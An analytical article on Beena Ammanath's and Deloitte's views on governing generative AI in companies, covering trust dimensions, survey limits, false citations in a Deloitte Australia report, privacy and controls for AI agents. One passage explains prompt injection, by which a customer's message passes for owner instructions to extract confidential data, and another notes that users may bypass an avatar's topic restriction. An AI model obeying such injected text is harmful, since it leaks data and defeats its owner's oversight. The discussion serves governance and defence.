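# Beena Ammanath on governing generative AI in business since 2023

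## Ammanath's role and the trust framework she applies

Beena Ammanath is a computer scientist and business executive who heads the Global Deloitte AI Institute, a unit of the accounting and consulting firm Deloitte that studies how companies use artificial intelligence. She wrote *Trustworthy AI* (2022) and *Zero Latency Leadership* (2023). Since OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, much of her work has dealt with generative AI, which produces new text, images, sound or code on request, and with what companies must do to keep control of it. She has set out her views in interviews, a signed column and reports written with colleagues. Deloitte has also published an unsigned paper on the subject that names her only as a contact, so it is weaker evidence of her own views.

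### Career and books

Ammanath recalled on the AI-First Podcast in early 2026 that when she studied computer science in the early 1990s, AI was one subject on the course and personalized advertising still seemed far-fetched. She started as a programmer and later led data science at GE and was chief technology officer for AI at Hewlett Packard Enterprise. She also worked for Thomson Reuters and Bank of America. Her official profile, Deloitte's *Beena Ammanath*, also lists British Telecom, two other Deloitte posts at its AI Academy and AI Incubator, and Humans For AI, a nonprofit she founded.

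Her industrial work shaped her main idea about trust, which is that different industries need different things from AI before they can trust it. In the early 2010s, most headlines about AI concerned bias, while she was trying to predict when jet engines would fail and how much power a wind turbine would generate. She told the podcast that bias hardly mattered in that work, and that she needed to know whether the algorithm was accurate and would give the same answer again. A doctor also needs a system whose reasoning someone can inspect, but a driver can follow a route from a maps app without knowing how the app chose it. *Trustworthy AI* grew out of such contrasts. She says the book sold only moderately until ChatGPT appeared, then became a bestseller about 18 months after publication.

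*Zero Latency Leadership* is less about AI governance than Ammanath's job might suggest. She describes it as a book about the qualities leaders need in a period of fast technical change, with AI as one technology beside quantum computing and space. But she says leaders must understand AI's basics, its tools, the talent it requires and "the governance and the risks that come with it." The publisher's release, Forbes Books' *Tech Activist and Author Shares Her Vision of the Future of Leadership* (2023), emphasizes trust, equity and sustainability, and learning to foresee a new tool's consequences before rolling it out. The book is a short primer for executives, at 186 pages according to Simon & Schuster's *Zero Latency Leadership* (2023). Forbes Books calls its model "fee-based," so the Forbes name on the cover is a weaker endorsement than it might seem.

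### The institute and Deloitte's interest

Ammanath calls the institute's work applied AI research. Her staff study how adopting technology companies' models affects the workforce at a business such as a bank or drug maker, what compliance and risk officers will have to deal with, and what maintenance will cost over the years. She says she had to figure these things out alone when she worked in industry, and the institute exists to collect and publish good practice so that others can move faster.

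Deloitte also sells advice on the same questions. Its clients for audit, consulting, tax and risk advice include nearly 90% of the Fortune Global 500, the world's largest companies by revenue, according to Deloitte's *Now decides next* (2025). Deloitte's unsigned 2023 paper, *Trust in the era of Generative AI*, ends with "Reach out for a conversation" above Ammanath's email address.

Deloitte's commercial interest is easiest to see in one recurring piece of advice. Ammanath warned in Fortune's *AI is stealing trust. Here's how companies can win it back* (2024) that the biggest risk is not using AI. Deloitte similarly argues at the end of the 2023 paper that, for many organizations, the risks of staying out are greater than those the technology creates, but it gives no figures for either. A company that adopts generative AI may well hire Deloitte to install it and then to govern it, while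 a company that waits needs much less of either service. The advice to adopt now may still be right, but it should carry little weight on Deloitte's word alone, and the firm's surveys, for reasons given below, cannot settle the matter either.

### The seven trust dimensions

Deloitte's Trustworthy AI framework consists of seven qualities by which a company can judge an AI system. Ammanath listed them in a ZDNET interview, *How Deloitte navigates ethics in the AI-driven workforce*. The business examples below come from the 2023 paper, except for the jet engine example, which is Ammanath's.

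- Transparent and explainable: people know when they are dealing with a machine and can get an understandable account of its decisions. A hospital labels a treatment recommendation as machine-made and attaches the reasons for it.
- Fair and impartial: the system serves different groups equally well. A chatbot fails this test if it uses the right idiom for customers in one region and misses the nuances in another.
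- Robust and reliable: the output is accurate and stays accurate over time. An engineer has to be able to depend on a forecast of jet engine failure.
- Safe and secure: nobody can easily turn the system against the company or its customers. The typical threat is a user who words a request so as to trick a chatbot into revealing confidential information.
- Responsible: the company has asked whether it should use AI for this purpose at all. A firm with a carbon target weighs the electricity that a model will consume.
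- Accountable: some person or organization answers for what the system does. A home goods retailer answers for the advice that its automated "AI spokesperson" gives to shoppers.
- Respectful of privacy: the company protects the personal data of customers, employees and suppliers. It might strip such data from the training material, or stop users from typing it in.

The opening list in Deloitte's paper has six items because it counts "accountable and responsible" as one, but the paper later discusses the two under separate headings. They are worth keeping separate because a company that takes full blame for a system it should never have built is accountable but not responsible.

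Ammanath does not expect every system to score well on all seven. In a January 2023 Fortune column, *Investors are pouring billions into artificial intelligence* (the byline misspells her name as "Ammananth"), she compared software that reconciles financial trades with software that predicts who will run short of food or housing. The trading software is unlikely to discriminate against anyone, so its owner should worry about the security of the model and its data. The other learns from historical records that may be full of hidden bias, so fairness comes first and data security is "somewhat less concerning." Her point about trading software is persuasive, but her lower concern for data security in the second case is doubtful, since lenders or fraudsters would like to see a file of households about to lose their homes.

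That example points to the framework's main weakness, which is that it provides good questions but no minimum standard. The company chooses which qualities matter for a given use and how much of each is enough. On responsibility, Deloitte says explicitly that enterprise leaders must judge for themselves, and that one organization may accept a use that another rejects. This flexibility lets the same seven dimensions apply to both a turbine and a chatbot, but it also lets a company in a hurry dismiss an inconvenient dimension as irrelevant.

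### Old risks and old methods

The central claim of the 2023 paper is that companies are "not starting from scratch" with generative AI. According to Deloitte, the new models accelerate and amplify risks AI always had, so the existing concepts and tools for trustworthy AI still apply, even if many of the problems have become subtler.

In this argument, each new worry corresponds to an old one. Hallucination, in which a model presents false output as true, is a problem of model reliability. Biased answers come, as in earlier systems, from bias hidden in the training and testing data. Tricking a chatbot into revealing secrets resembles older attacks that probed a model to reconstruct its underlying data. The earlier remedies therefore still apply: clear roles for people, risk reviews at set points in a project, and software that tracks the model's performance.

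The framework's existing questions work well for generative AI, since a manager is right to ask whether a chatbot is reliable, fair and secure. The claim that its methods still work is weaker, and Deloitte's own paper contains evidence against it. Large language models, the systems behind chatbots, can have billions of parameters (the internal numbers that training adjusts), and Deloitte concedes that working out why one produced a given answer "may be far out of reach, even for technical stakeholders." That undermines any older method that relied on experts understanding the model. Deloitte also imagines an AI spokesperson, a branded character that remembers each customer and talks to so many at once that no human could follow the conversations, and asks how a business could keep it trustworthy. Deloitte answers that the company deploying the tool is accountable for it, but does not explain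 how anyone would supervise it.

Ammanath's other statements do not fully agree with the 2023 paper. In a January 2024 report, she and her co-authors insisted that in matters of risk and governance generative AI is "definitely" not just another technology. That March, Fortune reported her view that AI introduces a whole new category of risk for brand trust. These remarks can still be consistent with the paper, because an old risk that grows large enough can feel like a new one. But although the paper argues that existing methods still apply, she does not go as far as saying they are enough.

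### Who speaks in each source

The interviews and the Fortune column are the best guide to Ammanath's own opinions. The 2023 paper has no named author, but it shares some of the column's phrasing. Both texts say there has "not been commensurate investment" in managing AI's risks, and both recommend safeguards "baked into" the whole life of a system and "waypoints" at which people make decisions. She may have drafted the paper, or a Deloitte writer may have worked from her column. Either way, it is fair to treat the paper as close to her thinking, but not to quote it as her words.

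The survey reports are joint work. Ammanath co-wrote Deloitte's *Now decides next* (2024), the first in a quarterly series on generative AI, with three others and co-signed its foreword. Deloitte lists other authors for the second report and only thanks her. She is a named author on the third, with Sniderman, Rowan and colleagues, and on the fourth (January 2025). She also co-wrote Deloitte's *State of AI in the Enterprise* (2026) with three others.

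In her column, Ammanath argued that no government could foresee the problems inside every enterprise, that each company knows its own AI best, and that business should not wait for lawmakers. A year later, in the first quarterly report, she and three co-authors found that 78% of surveyed leaders wanted more government regulation of AI, and commented that relying on companies as the primary gatekeepers "could potentially be dangerous." She may have changed her mind after a year of ChatGPT, or the comment may reflect a co-author's view rather than hers.

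### How Deloitte surveyed companies

Each survey went to senior people, from directors to board members, about half of them in IT and half in other parts of the business.

| Report | Fieldwork | Leaders | Countries | Ammanath's part |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First quarterly | October–December 2023 | 2,835 | 16 | Author |
| Second quarterly | January–February 2024 | 1,982 | 6 | Thanked |
| Third quarterly | May–June 2024 | 2,770 | 14 | Author |
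| Fourth quarterly | July–September 2024 | 2,773 | 14 | Author |
| State of AI in the Enterprise | August–September 2025 | 3,235 | 24 | Author |

Deloitte published the series annually before generative AI arrived and has since returned to that schedule. Ammanath says this is because AI products change much faster than the companies trying to use them, whose pace depends on their culture.

The samples are large but cover a narrow population. The 2025 survey included only companies with at least one AI system in daily use, and respondents had to help make their company's AI decisions or manage the technology. This excluded companies that had avoided AI or had tried it and given it up entirely. The results therefore do not measure how common AI is in business overall. They also cannot be used to test Ammanath's warning that the biggest risk is not using AI, because that would require a comparison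 with companies that do not use it.

The leaders were also rating their own organizations. The 30% who called their company highly prepared on risk and governance were reporting their confidence, and no one inspected the controls. Such answers also depend on who is asked. In Deloitte's fourth quarterly survey, 21% of top executives felt that generative AI was already transforming their organization, compared with 8% of the respondents below them. Deloitte had also questioned leaders' self-assessments in its first report, where 44% claimed high or very high expertise in a technology that most companies had barely begun to use.

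A shift of a few points between 2024 and 2025 could come from the change in the countries sampled. The 2025 sample includes ten countries that were absent in 2024, among them Saudi Arabia, the United Arab Emirates and Poland, and these ten account for 405 of the 3,235 answers, or about one in eight. Larger shifts are harder to explain this way.

The figures that Ammanath quoted to ZDNET come from a different and much smaller study, an online poll of 100 senior executives at US companies that an independent research firm ran from January 17 to 22, 2024. She said that 84% of executives reported using AI in their organizations, that about 45% of organizations were training staff in it, and that there was a trend toward hiring specialists such as AI ethics researchers (53%). Even a perfectly random sample of 100 would have a margin of error of about ten percentage points either way. Deloitte's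 *Importance of ethical AI guidelines and policies corresponds with revenue growth* (2024) defines the 53% as companies "currently hiring or planning to hire" such researchers, so some of them may never have employed one. The title's claim about revenue growth rests on the opinion of the 55% of executives who said that ethical guidelines for new technology matter for revenue growth; Deloitte did not compare the revenues of companies with and without them.

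## The risks she names: false output, copyright, privacy and misuse

Ammanath holds that which risk of generative AI matters most depends on how the system is used, so a company should start from what the system will do and consider the consequences of an error there. People tend to treat trust in AI as "one size fits all," she told the AI-First Podcast, "and it's really not."

### How the use decides the risk

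In Ammanath's jet engine example, accuracy matters most because the airline acts on a failure forecast by pulling the engine for inspection. A false alarm grounds a plane, and a missed failure can kill people. Skewed training data can still do harm, since a model trained mostly on engines flown in mild climates may forecast badly for engines flown in desert dust. But this makes the forecast less accurate without treating anyone unfairly, which is why Ammanath could set bias aside.

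In medicine, Ammanath wants AI to be reliable and to give reasoning that a doctor can inspect. Her example is a diagnosis by several AI agents (systems that carry out multi-step tasks): one reads the scan, another checks for drug interactions and a third looks at existing conditions. A company seeking approval from the US Food and Drug Administration would have to show what each agent contributed to the result. A map app needs much less of both, because a bad route usually delays the driver by a few minutes, and the driver can see that the road is closed and turn around.

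Ammanath argued for this rule before ChatGPT, in ML Minutes' *Building Trustworthy AI with Beena Ammanath of Deloitte* (2021), a podcast episode whose publicity also used a failing plane engine as its example. The systems she had in mind each did one job, so a company could determine the main risk once, before installing them. A chatbot has no fixed job. An employee may use it in one morning to polish an email, summarize a court case and find a source, and the consequences of an error differ each time. The rule still applies, but someone, in practice often the employee, has to apply it to every task.

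### Why fluent text can be false

A language model writes by predicting the next word from patterns in its training text. Lazzaro (2023), in *Generative A.I.’s hallucination problem*, explained that ChatGPT therefore produces what fits a pattern, whether or not it is true. The most likely continuation is often correct, but where the training text contained little on a subject, the model can still fill in the expected form. For example, it can supply a plausible author, title, publisher and year for a book that does not exist. Deloitte's unsigned web page *Proactive risk management in Generative AI* covers this danger and adds that a cited source makes the answer look more trustworthy to the user.

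Deloitte nevertheless wrote in its 2023 paper on trust that hallucination is not "even the most significant" risk. A company that treats hallucination as a reliability problem can draw on engineers' long experience with unreliable machines. Engineers measure how often a part fails, learn under what conditions, and add safeguards for the failures that remain. *Why Generative AI Fails*, from INFORMS, a professional society for operations research, independently makes a similar case.

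The comparison with engineering is useful, but it makes the problem look easier than it is. People soon learn whether a forecast about an engine was right, because the engine either fails or keeps running, but a false footnote can stay in a report for years before anyone checks it. Deloitte also never names the risk it considers most significant, so its ranking is hard to test.

Ammanath attributes the errors to the technology's immaturity, saying that developers release models without testing them in every possible situation. The linguist Emily Bender was more pessimistic in 2023, saying that the problem "isn't fixable" because companies want to use these tools for purposes that do not match how the tools work.

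The amount of false output also depends on how readily a model guesses. The testing firm Artificial Analysis takes the questions a model fails to answer correctly and measures how often it gave a wrong answer instead of declining to answer.

That rate is easy to misread because it is a share of the questions a model fails to answer correctly, not of all its answers. Suppose two models each fail to answer 300 of 1,000 questions correctly. If one answers falsely in 60% of those cases and declines to answer the rest, it gives 180 false answers. If the other answers falsely in only 5%, it gives 15, although both models answer 700 questions correctly. A developer can therefore reduce false answers by getting a model to decline more often, without training it on new facts. That weakens Bender's conclusion, but the model may then also decline some questions it would have answered correctly.

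### Whether AI must be more reliable than people

Ammanath holds AI to a higher standard than people. When the podcast's host, Jon Herstein, asked whether patients expect their doctor to be right every time, she said they do not, but they do expect it of technology. Her reason is scale. Her two children in college make mistakes that affect themselves and the people around them, whereas an AI system's mistake could reach millions, and its owner would have to "go back and fix millions of errors." She dislikes comparisons of AI to a growing child.

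Scale alone does not justify the higher standard. Suppose doctors misread 5% of scans and a system misreads 1%. Over a million scans, the system would make 10,000 mistakes and the doctors 50,000. A better argument is that the system's errors are alike. Doctors have different blind spots and catch some of one another's mistakes, but every copy of a model may miss the same kind of tumor. The developer can correct all the copies at once, but that does not help patients who have already been misdiagnosed, and Ammanath's point about going back is strong here.

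Ammanath said that a clinician should not fully trust an agent that is less than 100% reliable, yet moments later she praised AI for making care more accessible to people who wait a long time for a specialist. Some of those patients may be better off with an imperfect system than with months of waiting, and demanding perfection would deny them that option. She is more convincing when she returns to her rule that how much to trust an agent depends on the industry and on where a company deploys it.

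### Deloitte Australia's false citations

In July 2025 Australia's Department of Employment and Workplace Relations published a 237-page report by Deloitte Australia on the IT system that automates penalties for welfare recipients. According to *Deloitte was caught using AI in $290,000 report* (Paoli, 2025), the report cited academic works that do not exist and included an invented quotation from a federal court judgment. Chris Rudge, who researches health and welfare law at Sydney University, noticed that it credited Lisa Burton Crawford, a law professor at the same university, with a book that he had never heard of and that was outside her field.

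Deloitte confirmed that AI tools had produced the citation errors in a letter of September 2, 2025, included in the Australian Department of Finance's *FOI 25-26/084* (2025). The project team had used generative AI to analyze the welfare system's code. For this use, Deloitte wrote a proposal setting out the risks and how it would reduce them, and the department agreed after an internal assessment. At the end of the project, the team also used ChatGPT and Deloitte's in-house tool, MyAssist, to shorten a summary of a court case and to "complete and format citations." Deloitte mentions no risk assessment for this second use.

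That is a hard case for Ammanath's rule. Everyone could see that analyzing government code was risky, but the errors that embarrassed the firm came from what looked like clerical work. A model that completes a citation, rather than just formatting facts the writer has supplied, has to fill in missing facts and is likely to invent them. The rule would have helped only if someone on the team had noticed the difference between formatting and completing.

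The firm already had the kind of controls that Deloitte recommends. Every team member had received training in responsible use, including the need to check output against the sources. MyAssist ran in a private cloud, which protected confidential data but did not prevent false citations. Deloitte wrote in September that staff had reviewed the output and caught some errors but not all. Six weeks later, in a letter of apology from its chief executive, Joanne Gorton, Deloitte (2025) accepted that "appropriate review and oversight processes were not followed."

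Both accounts can be true if staff did some checking but less than the firm's rules required. Any company that copies these controls needs to enforce the required review if the firm's staff skipped it, or improve it if they completed it and still missed books that do not exist.

Outsiders found the problem, and Deloitte began investigating after the Australian Financial Review asked about four of the sources on August 22. Deloitte then checked further and found more errors. The Department of Employment and Workplace Relations put a revised report online on October 3, and its page for the *Targeted Compliance Framework Assurance Review* (2025) records another round of corrections on February 3, 2026.

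Deloitte maintained that the October changes did not affect the report's findings. The Department of Employment and Workplace Relations warned the firm, in a letter included in the department's *Targeted Compliance Framework* papers, that the errors risked "undermining the substance and credibility" of the work, although its spokesperson later said the substance remained. Deloitte refunded just over A$97,000 of a contract of about A$440,000, or 22%, by CFO Dive's figures. That December, officials were still reviewing Deloitte Australia's listing as an approved government supplier, according to Bloomberg Law's *Australian Lawmakers Question Deloitte and KPMG on AI Misuse* (2025).

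In November, Fortune (2025) reported that a Deloitte study for the Canadian province of Newfoundland and Labrador also appeared to contain fabricated research. The study cost just under $1.6 million.

Neither case reflects on Ammanath, because Deloitte's national firms are separate legal entities and public accounts don't connect her with either report. She does not appear to have commented publicly on the Australian one. Two cases are also too few to show how often Deloitte's reports contain such errors. But the Australian case is a fair test of the firm's controls, since training, a private tool and a human check together failed to stop an error that an academic reader spotted at once.

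### Copyright and attribution

A model can also reproduce a real source without credit. Deloitte warns on its unsigned page that output may amount to plagiarism or infringe copyright even when the model cites its sources accurately, and that a person will be accountable for it. It then asks how much productivity a company gains if people must check attribution by hand.

How long it takes to check AI output depends on what the checker is looking for. Confirming that a cited book exists takes a minute or two in a library catalog. Confirming that it supports the claim means reading part of it, which may take longer than writing the sentence did. Establishing that an uncredited paragraph is original is hardest, because the checker does not know which source to compare it with. Text-matching software can help, but it will miss a close paraphrase or a source outside its database. A company may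 reasonably accept some of this risk for a memo that only colleagues will read. For a published report, the checking may well cancel the time saved by using AI.

In the 2023 paper, Deloitte also asked, under the heading of privacy, whether a company would legally own a product prototype that AI had helped to design. It gave no answer, but US law now largely settles the question. In *Thaler v. Perlmutter* (2025), the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., ruled that a copyrighted work must have a human author. The US Copyright Office had concluded that January, in *Copyright and Artificial Intelligence, Part 2*, that people can copyright what they add themselves, such as their own text or a creative arrangement of AI-made material, but that prompts alone do not give them enough control over the result. A rival may therefore be free to copy a design that came straight from a prompt, unless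 a patent or some other right protects it. How much human editing is enough for copyright depends on the case.

Courts have not settled whether developers may train models on protected works without permission. In February 2025, a federal district court in Delaware ruled against ROSS Intelligence, which had used Westlaw's case summaries to train a competing legal search tool, but the court distinguished that tool from generative AI. In June, two California judges found that AI companies' training was fair use, the US exception that permits some unlicensed copying, though one of them said that copying protected works for training without permission will often be illegal. Anthropic paid $1.5 billion to settle claims over pirated books, and authors and news publishers are still suing OpenAI and Microsoft.

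Those disputes mainly concern the companies that build models. A business that only uses a model is more exposed to the first two problems, since it can publish a copied passage or lack ownership of its own design regardless of how the training cases end.

### Keeping personal data out

In a Deloitte survey covered in eWeek's *Can AI Be Trusted?*, 40% of respondents named data privacy as a top concern about generative AI. In a Deloitte press release about one of the firm's ethics surveys, Ammanath said that continuing caution about the technology's risks called for "specific, evolved ethical frameworks". The 2023 paper offers three tactics for privacy, each with a weakness that Deloitte does not discuss.

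The first safeguard is to remove personal data before training or testing a model. Deleting names and account numbers is fairly simple, but a postal code, a birth date and a job title may together identify one person. Free text is harder to clean because any sentence in a complaint letter can identify its writer.

Synthetic data replaces real records with artificial ones. A program analyzes the real data and generates artificial customers or patients with similar overall patterns. It is hard to decide how similar to make them. If the imitation is very close, it can reproduce an unusual real person, such as the only patient in a region with a rare disease. A looser imitation protects that patient but may lose the rare cases that are most important for the model to learn.

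The last tactic is to stop users from typing personal data into the system. Software can scan each prompt and block it or warn the user. Harmonic Security found that 8.5% of the prompts it analyzed potentially put sensitive information at risk. Its chief executive, Alastair Paterson, told SiliconANGLE (2025) that blocking or warning dealt with most cases, though the company has a commercial interest in that conclusion. Filters also recognize a card number far more easily than a paragraph describing an unnamed patient.

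Blocking works only on tools the company can monitor. In June 2025, Fortune cited a study in which nearly all companies had employees using unapproved apps, and nearly half had employees using AI applications that the study considered high-risk. Many people also use free versions of chatbots, and some providers train their models on what those users type. According to *How is Generative AI Reshaping Workplace Compliance* in MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East, once someone enters data in a public AI system, the company loses direct control over how the provider stores and uses it. A strict filter on the approved tool may increase the risk if it leads employees to use their own phones instead, which is one reason Ammanath wants companies to give staff a secure place to experiment.

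These tactics do not fully meet Deloitte's own definition of privacy. *Building Trustworthy Generative AI*, the web version of the 2023 paper, defines a private system as one that does not use or keep data beyond its stated purpose and duration, and that lets users choose whether to share their data. A company could block every card number and still not meet this definition if it trained a sales chatbot on messages customers had sent to its complaints department.

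### Manipulated prompts and faked video

A typical chatbot receives its owner's instructions and the customer's message as one stream of text, with no firm barrier between them, so a cleverly worded message can pass for an instruction from the owner. Deloitte calls this "prompt spoofing"; security researchers usually call it prompt injection. Training can make a model more resistant, but the owner cannot foresee every wording. The dependable protection is to give the model no access to secrets, but a customer service chatbot needs to see some customer records to be useful.

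The main example of deliberate misuse in Deloitte's 2023 paper is a group making a realistic video of a political candidate it opposes "saying and doing untoward things." In this scenario, voters begin to doubt what is true, and the confusion weakens democratic government. Deloitte expected such material to be cheap, quick to make and easy to tailor to its audience.

Part of that scenario soon came true, though with audio instead of video. Two days before New Hampshire's presidential primary in January 2024, thousands of voters received a phone call in which an AI-generated imitation of President Joe Biden's voice urged them not to vote in it. The state attorney general's office warned the public before the polls opened. The political consultant Steve Kramer had commissioned the call, and the Federal Communications Commission later fined him $6 million. It is unclear from this case how many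 voters the call deceived, or whether people came to doubt genuine recordings as well.

Deloitte suggests in the 2023 paper that AI-made images may need a watermark to show their origin. Watermarks can work for a company that wants its customers' trust, but a campaign trying to mislead voters has no reason to add them.

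## The controls she recommends for companies, vendors and AI agents

A watermark is a technical control, but Ammanath says companies also need controls in two other areas, process and literacy. She described literacy in AI-First Podcast's *The future of AI is about autonomous agents taking charge* as people throughout the company understanding what AI can do and how it goes wrong. Deloitte's 2023 paper uses a similar division into people, processes and technologies.

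### Guardrails built in from the start

A guardrail limits what an AI system may do. Ammanath wants engineers to add guardrails while they design a system, because adding them to a finished product is very hard. Her example is a pilot website for Deloitte's January 2026 survey report. A visitor clicks on a picture of one of the four authors, and a lifelike avatar of that person discusses the report. Ammanath said the language model behind the avatars had learned only from the report, so an avatar asked about the weather or a sports score replies "I don't know."

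Her description of the training is probably imprecise. A model cannot learn to hold a conversation from 40 pages of text, so Deloitte more likely took a general model and instructed it to answer only from the report. A clever user may be able to bypass that instruction and extract knowledge from outside the report, which a model trained only on the report would not contain.

A question about the weather is also an easy test. A harder one would be how many banks have mature governance of AI agents, since the report gives that figure only for all companies together. The avatar might wrongly apply the overall figure to banks, and the visitor would hear it from an avatar with an author's face. The guardrail keeps the avatar on topic, but someone still has to check its answers.

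### Checks when a company builds or buys

Process controls are questions asked at fixed points in a company's existing work. Ammanath would add checks on trust and transparency to software development, and also to purchasing because vendors' products often include AI. A routine update may also add an AI feature to a program that staff have used for years.

Such checks work only on projects that go through them. Deloitte interviewed 15 executives and AI leaders for its January 2026 report and learned that some organizations had deployed models without formal oversight. One leader discovered that their company had no clear inventory of the AI tools it was running. Even with excellent questions for vendors, that company could have asked only about the tools it knew it had. An inventory has to come first, though Ammanath did not mention one on the podcast.

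### People and the sandbox

Ammanath uses the example of a marketing intern evaluating a marketing tool to show who needs AI literacy. The intern has to know what to ask the vendor and which expert to call if the answers are worrying. The example is a good one because the legal department may never hear of a tool that costs $20 a month.

In its 2023 paper, Deloitte also recommends clear roles and suggests an AI ethics advisory board. Ammanath told ZDNET that chief ethics officers cannot carry the responsibility alone. She cited the firm's small poll of executives, in which 52% said boards of directors are always involved in making AI ethics policy, and 52% said the same of chief ethics officers. An advisory board that meets four times a year can't do much about a tool that goes wrong between meetings, so the company also needs a named employee with the authority to switch it off.

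Ammanath wants every employee to have a sandbox, a secure internal environment for trying AI tools without putting confidential data into public ones. She would not restrict it to the IT department, because marketing and product teams can have good ideas too. Deloitte's staff use the company's own version, Sidekick, for writing and brainstorming. As the Australian report showed, a private tool protects data but can still produce false output.

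Employees can bypass a sandbox by using a chatbot on their phones, and many companies would not notice. Only 22% of respondents to a survey by the accounting firm EisnerAmper said their organizations monitor AI use, according to Accounting Today's *Many expect to use AI agents*. The survey also found that 11% block ChatGPT and other public models. This qualifies Ammanath's remark that no company still blocks AI completely, although some of those organizations may offer a private tool instead.

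### When a vendor changes the model

A vendor can replace the model inside a product after a company has carefully checked and bought it. Ammanath asks whether the company will test the new version before employees get it. She says the contract has to cover this, but does not say what terms it should include.

Ammanath's January 2023 column gives the case of a retailer that buys a tool to predict which sales technique will work on each shopper. The tool combines camera footage, customer data and live analysis of behavior, and it is one of dozens of AI tools in the business.

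Suppose the vendor installs a new model overnight, and the tool begins to rate older shoppers as unlikely to buy. Sales staff follow the ratings and stop approaching those shoppers. Nothing crashes and total sales barely move, so the retailer could go months without noticing.

The contract should require the vendor to announce a new model some weeks ahead, provide it for testing and keep the old one running in the meantime. It should also specify who pays for harm and give the retailer access to the records needed to investigate it. A large chain can insist on these terms, but a shop with ten employees usually has to accept the vendor's standard contract. The shop's best protection may be to avoid tools whose errors would be serious.

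For the retest, the retailer can run the same past shopper visits through both versions and compare the ratings by age and other relevant groups. An average score would not show this fault, since the new model could be more accurate overall but worse for older people. The retailer should also keep the test set to itself, or the vendor could tune the model to pass it.

The named owner decides whether the new version is good enough and takes the call when a sales assistant notices something odd. After an error, the owner must find out how long it lasted and whom it affected. Without an owner, the notice that the contract requires from the vendor may sit unread in a purchasing inbox.

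### Who answers for the error

Deloitte said in 2023 that an organization deploying a tool is accountable for the tool's output and the consequences, whether it built the model or bought access. Ammanath sounded less certain in 2026, when she said, "It just gets complicated." She asked whether accountability lay with the vendor that upgraded the model, the company that put it to a use the vendor had not considered, or the chief information officer who approved the purchase.

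The two positions are compatible because they concern different relationships. The older shopper has no contract with the vendor and has probably never heard of it, so the retailer has to answer for the poor service. Deloitte Australia was in the retailer's position when it refunded part of its fee over citations that AI tools had invented. The retailer and vendor should split the cost according to what each did. A vendor that changed the model without notice deserves more of the blame than one whose customer ignored the notice. Within the retailer, blame should depend on who had the power to act, so an officer who approved a sound product two years ago should not be blamed for a later version that nobody submitted for review.

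Deloitte's rule is the better starting point because it gives the injured person somewhere to complain. But the company also has to settle Ammanath's questions before anything goes wrong, because afterwards everyone involved has a reason to blame someone else. Many companies have not settled them. *AI is reshaping work, but businesses are slow to adapt* (van der Ceelen, 2026) reports that in Deloitte's latest survey of 3,500 leaders in 25 countries, it was unclear at 23% of organizations who is responsible when an AI system produces a bad outcome.

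### Why agents need more

The retailer's tool only makes recommendations, which a sales assistant can ignore, but an AI agent makes the purchase, sends the message or changes the record itself. Ammanath and her co-authors therefore call for four further controls in the January 2026 report. They mention an airline whose agents rebook flights and reroute bags, and the controls might work there as follows.

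- Limits on independent decisions: the agent may move a passenger to another flight on the same route at no extra charge, and may do nothing else alone.
- Human approval: an employee has to confirm any refund above a set amount.
- Live monitoring: software raises an alarm if an agent that normally rebooks 50 passengers an hour suddenly rebooks 500.
- Records of actions: a log preserves the passenger's request, the data the agent looked up and every change it made.

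Limits are the most dependable of these controls, provided the airline enforces them in the booking system rather than only in the agent's instructions. Human approval gets weaker as volume grows, since an employee who confirms 400 refunds a day will soon click without reading. Monitoring catches a sudden surge but can miss a small error that repeats steadily. A log shows what the agent did but may not show why.

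Supervising AI agents also takes labor. A former telecommunications executive told Deloitte's interviewers that the company had expected to automate jobs, but that agents would at first create more work for existing staff. Employees would have to monitor the agents' results and step in whenever an agent needed a person's approval.

In the 2025 survey behind the report, 23% of companies used agents at least moderately and 74% expected to within two years, but only 21% judged that they had a mature model for governing them. These are shares of all the companies surveyed, and Deloitte does not report how many of the 23% are also among the 21%.

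Other surveys suggest a similar shortage of controls. Accounting Today compares Deloitte's result with a poll by AuditBoard, a seller of risk-management software, in which 25% said they had fully implemented an AI governance program. In a separate Deloitte survey on readiness for AI agents, 70% of leaders did not feel they could trust and govern the agents.

The forecast of 74% looks doubtful for smaller companies. In McKinsey's survey *The state of AI in 2026* (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and Chui, 2026), 40% of respondents at organizations with revenues above $1 billion were scaling up agents, up from 27% a year earlier. At smaller organizations the share stayed at 22%.

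Van der Ceelen writes that 40% of companies already let AI decide or act without human approval to some or a moderate extent. In the same survey, 81% of companies reported faster decision-making and execution, according to Deloitte's *Enterprise AI Enters an ROI Reckoning* (2026). Companies are paying largely for that speed, but it also leaves people less time to intervene.

### Managing agents like staff

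Ammanath advises managers to apply some of the processes they use for people to AI agents and adjust them with experience. Managers might train agents, put them on performance improvement plans and eventually retire them, while checking that they are not "going rogue" or "slacking off." She is unsure how far to take the comparison with employees. She pointed out that a company doesn't pay its agents, so they may be better described as a tool or a platform.

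Reviews and improvement plans are too slow to be the main control on an agent. A performance review addresses problems months after they occur, and is useful only if the same employee is still there afterward. An agent can send thousands of emails in a morning, and its vendor may replace the model overnight, so a good record is a weaker guide to what it will do next. Companies already apply stricter controls to some people, however good their reviews are. Banks, for example, limit what a trader may risk and require a second signature on large payments. Managers should apply similar controls to agents first, then use reviews to help decide whether an agent is worth keeping.

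Managers also need to be able to stop an agent quickly, which may be hard. In Deloitte's *North American CFOs cite AI cost-governance gaps in third-quarter 2026 survey* (2026), most organizations would need several business days or longer to pause AI use that had exceeded its approved cost. The delay may come from approvals rather than the lack of a technical way to stop the AI. Even so, a company that needs a week to stop overspending should find out how long it would need to stop an agent that is refunding the wrong customers.

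In Ammanath's example of a diagnosis by several agents, each agent has a different task, so they may not be able to catch one another's mistakes as colleagues on a ward sometimes do. Agents built on the same model may also share its blind spots. A person still has to answer for the combined result because, as Deloitte wrote in 2023, nobody can meaningfully hold a model accountable.

### Boards and the claim about leadership

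Ammanath speaks to many company boards and says their questions have changed. About three years ago they asked about risk and governance. More recently they have asked what their competitors are doing, and how to help executives innovate faster while the board looks after governance. A board can do both, but one that has been demanding speed will find it harder to use its power to tell a chief executive to wait. It could at least ask which AI agents act without approval, who owns each one and how quickly that person can stop it.

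Deloitte says in the January 2026 report that companies whose senior leaders actively shape AI governance "achieve significantly greater business value" than those that leave it to technical teams. It gives no figure or source for this, and none of the survey questions printed in the report is about who runs governance. Even a strong correlation would not prove that senior leaders' involvement creates the extra value, since a chief executive who takes an interest in governance probably also gives AI projects more money and better staff. A simpler reason to involve senior leaders is that they can overrule a profitable division that wants to launch too early, though this may prevent harm without raising profits.

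### Whether waiting is riskier than adopting

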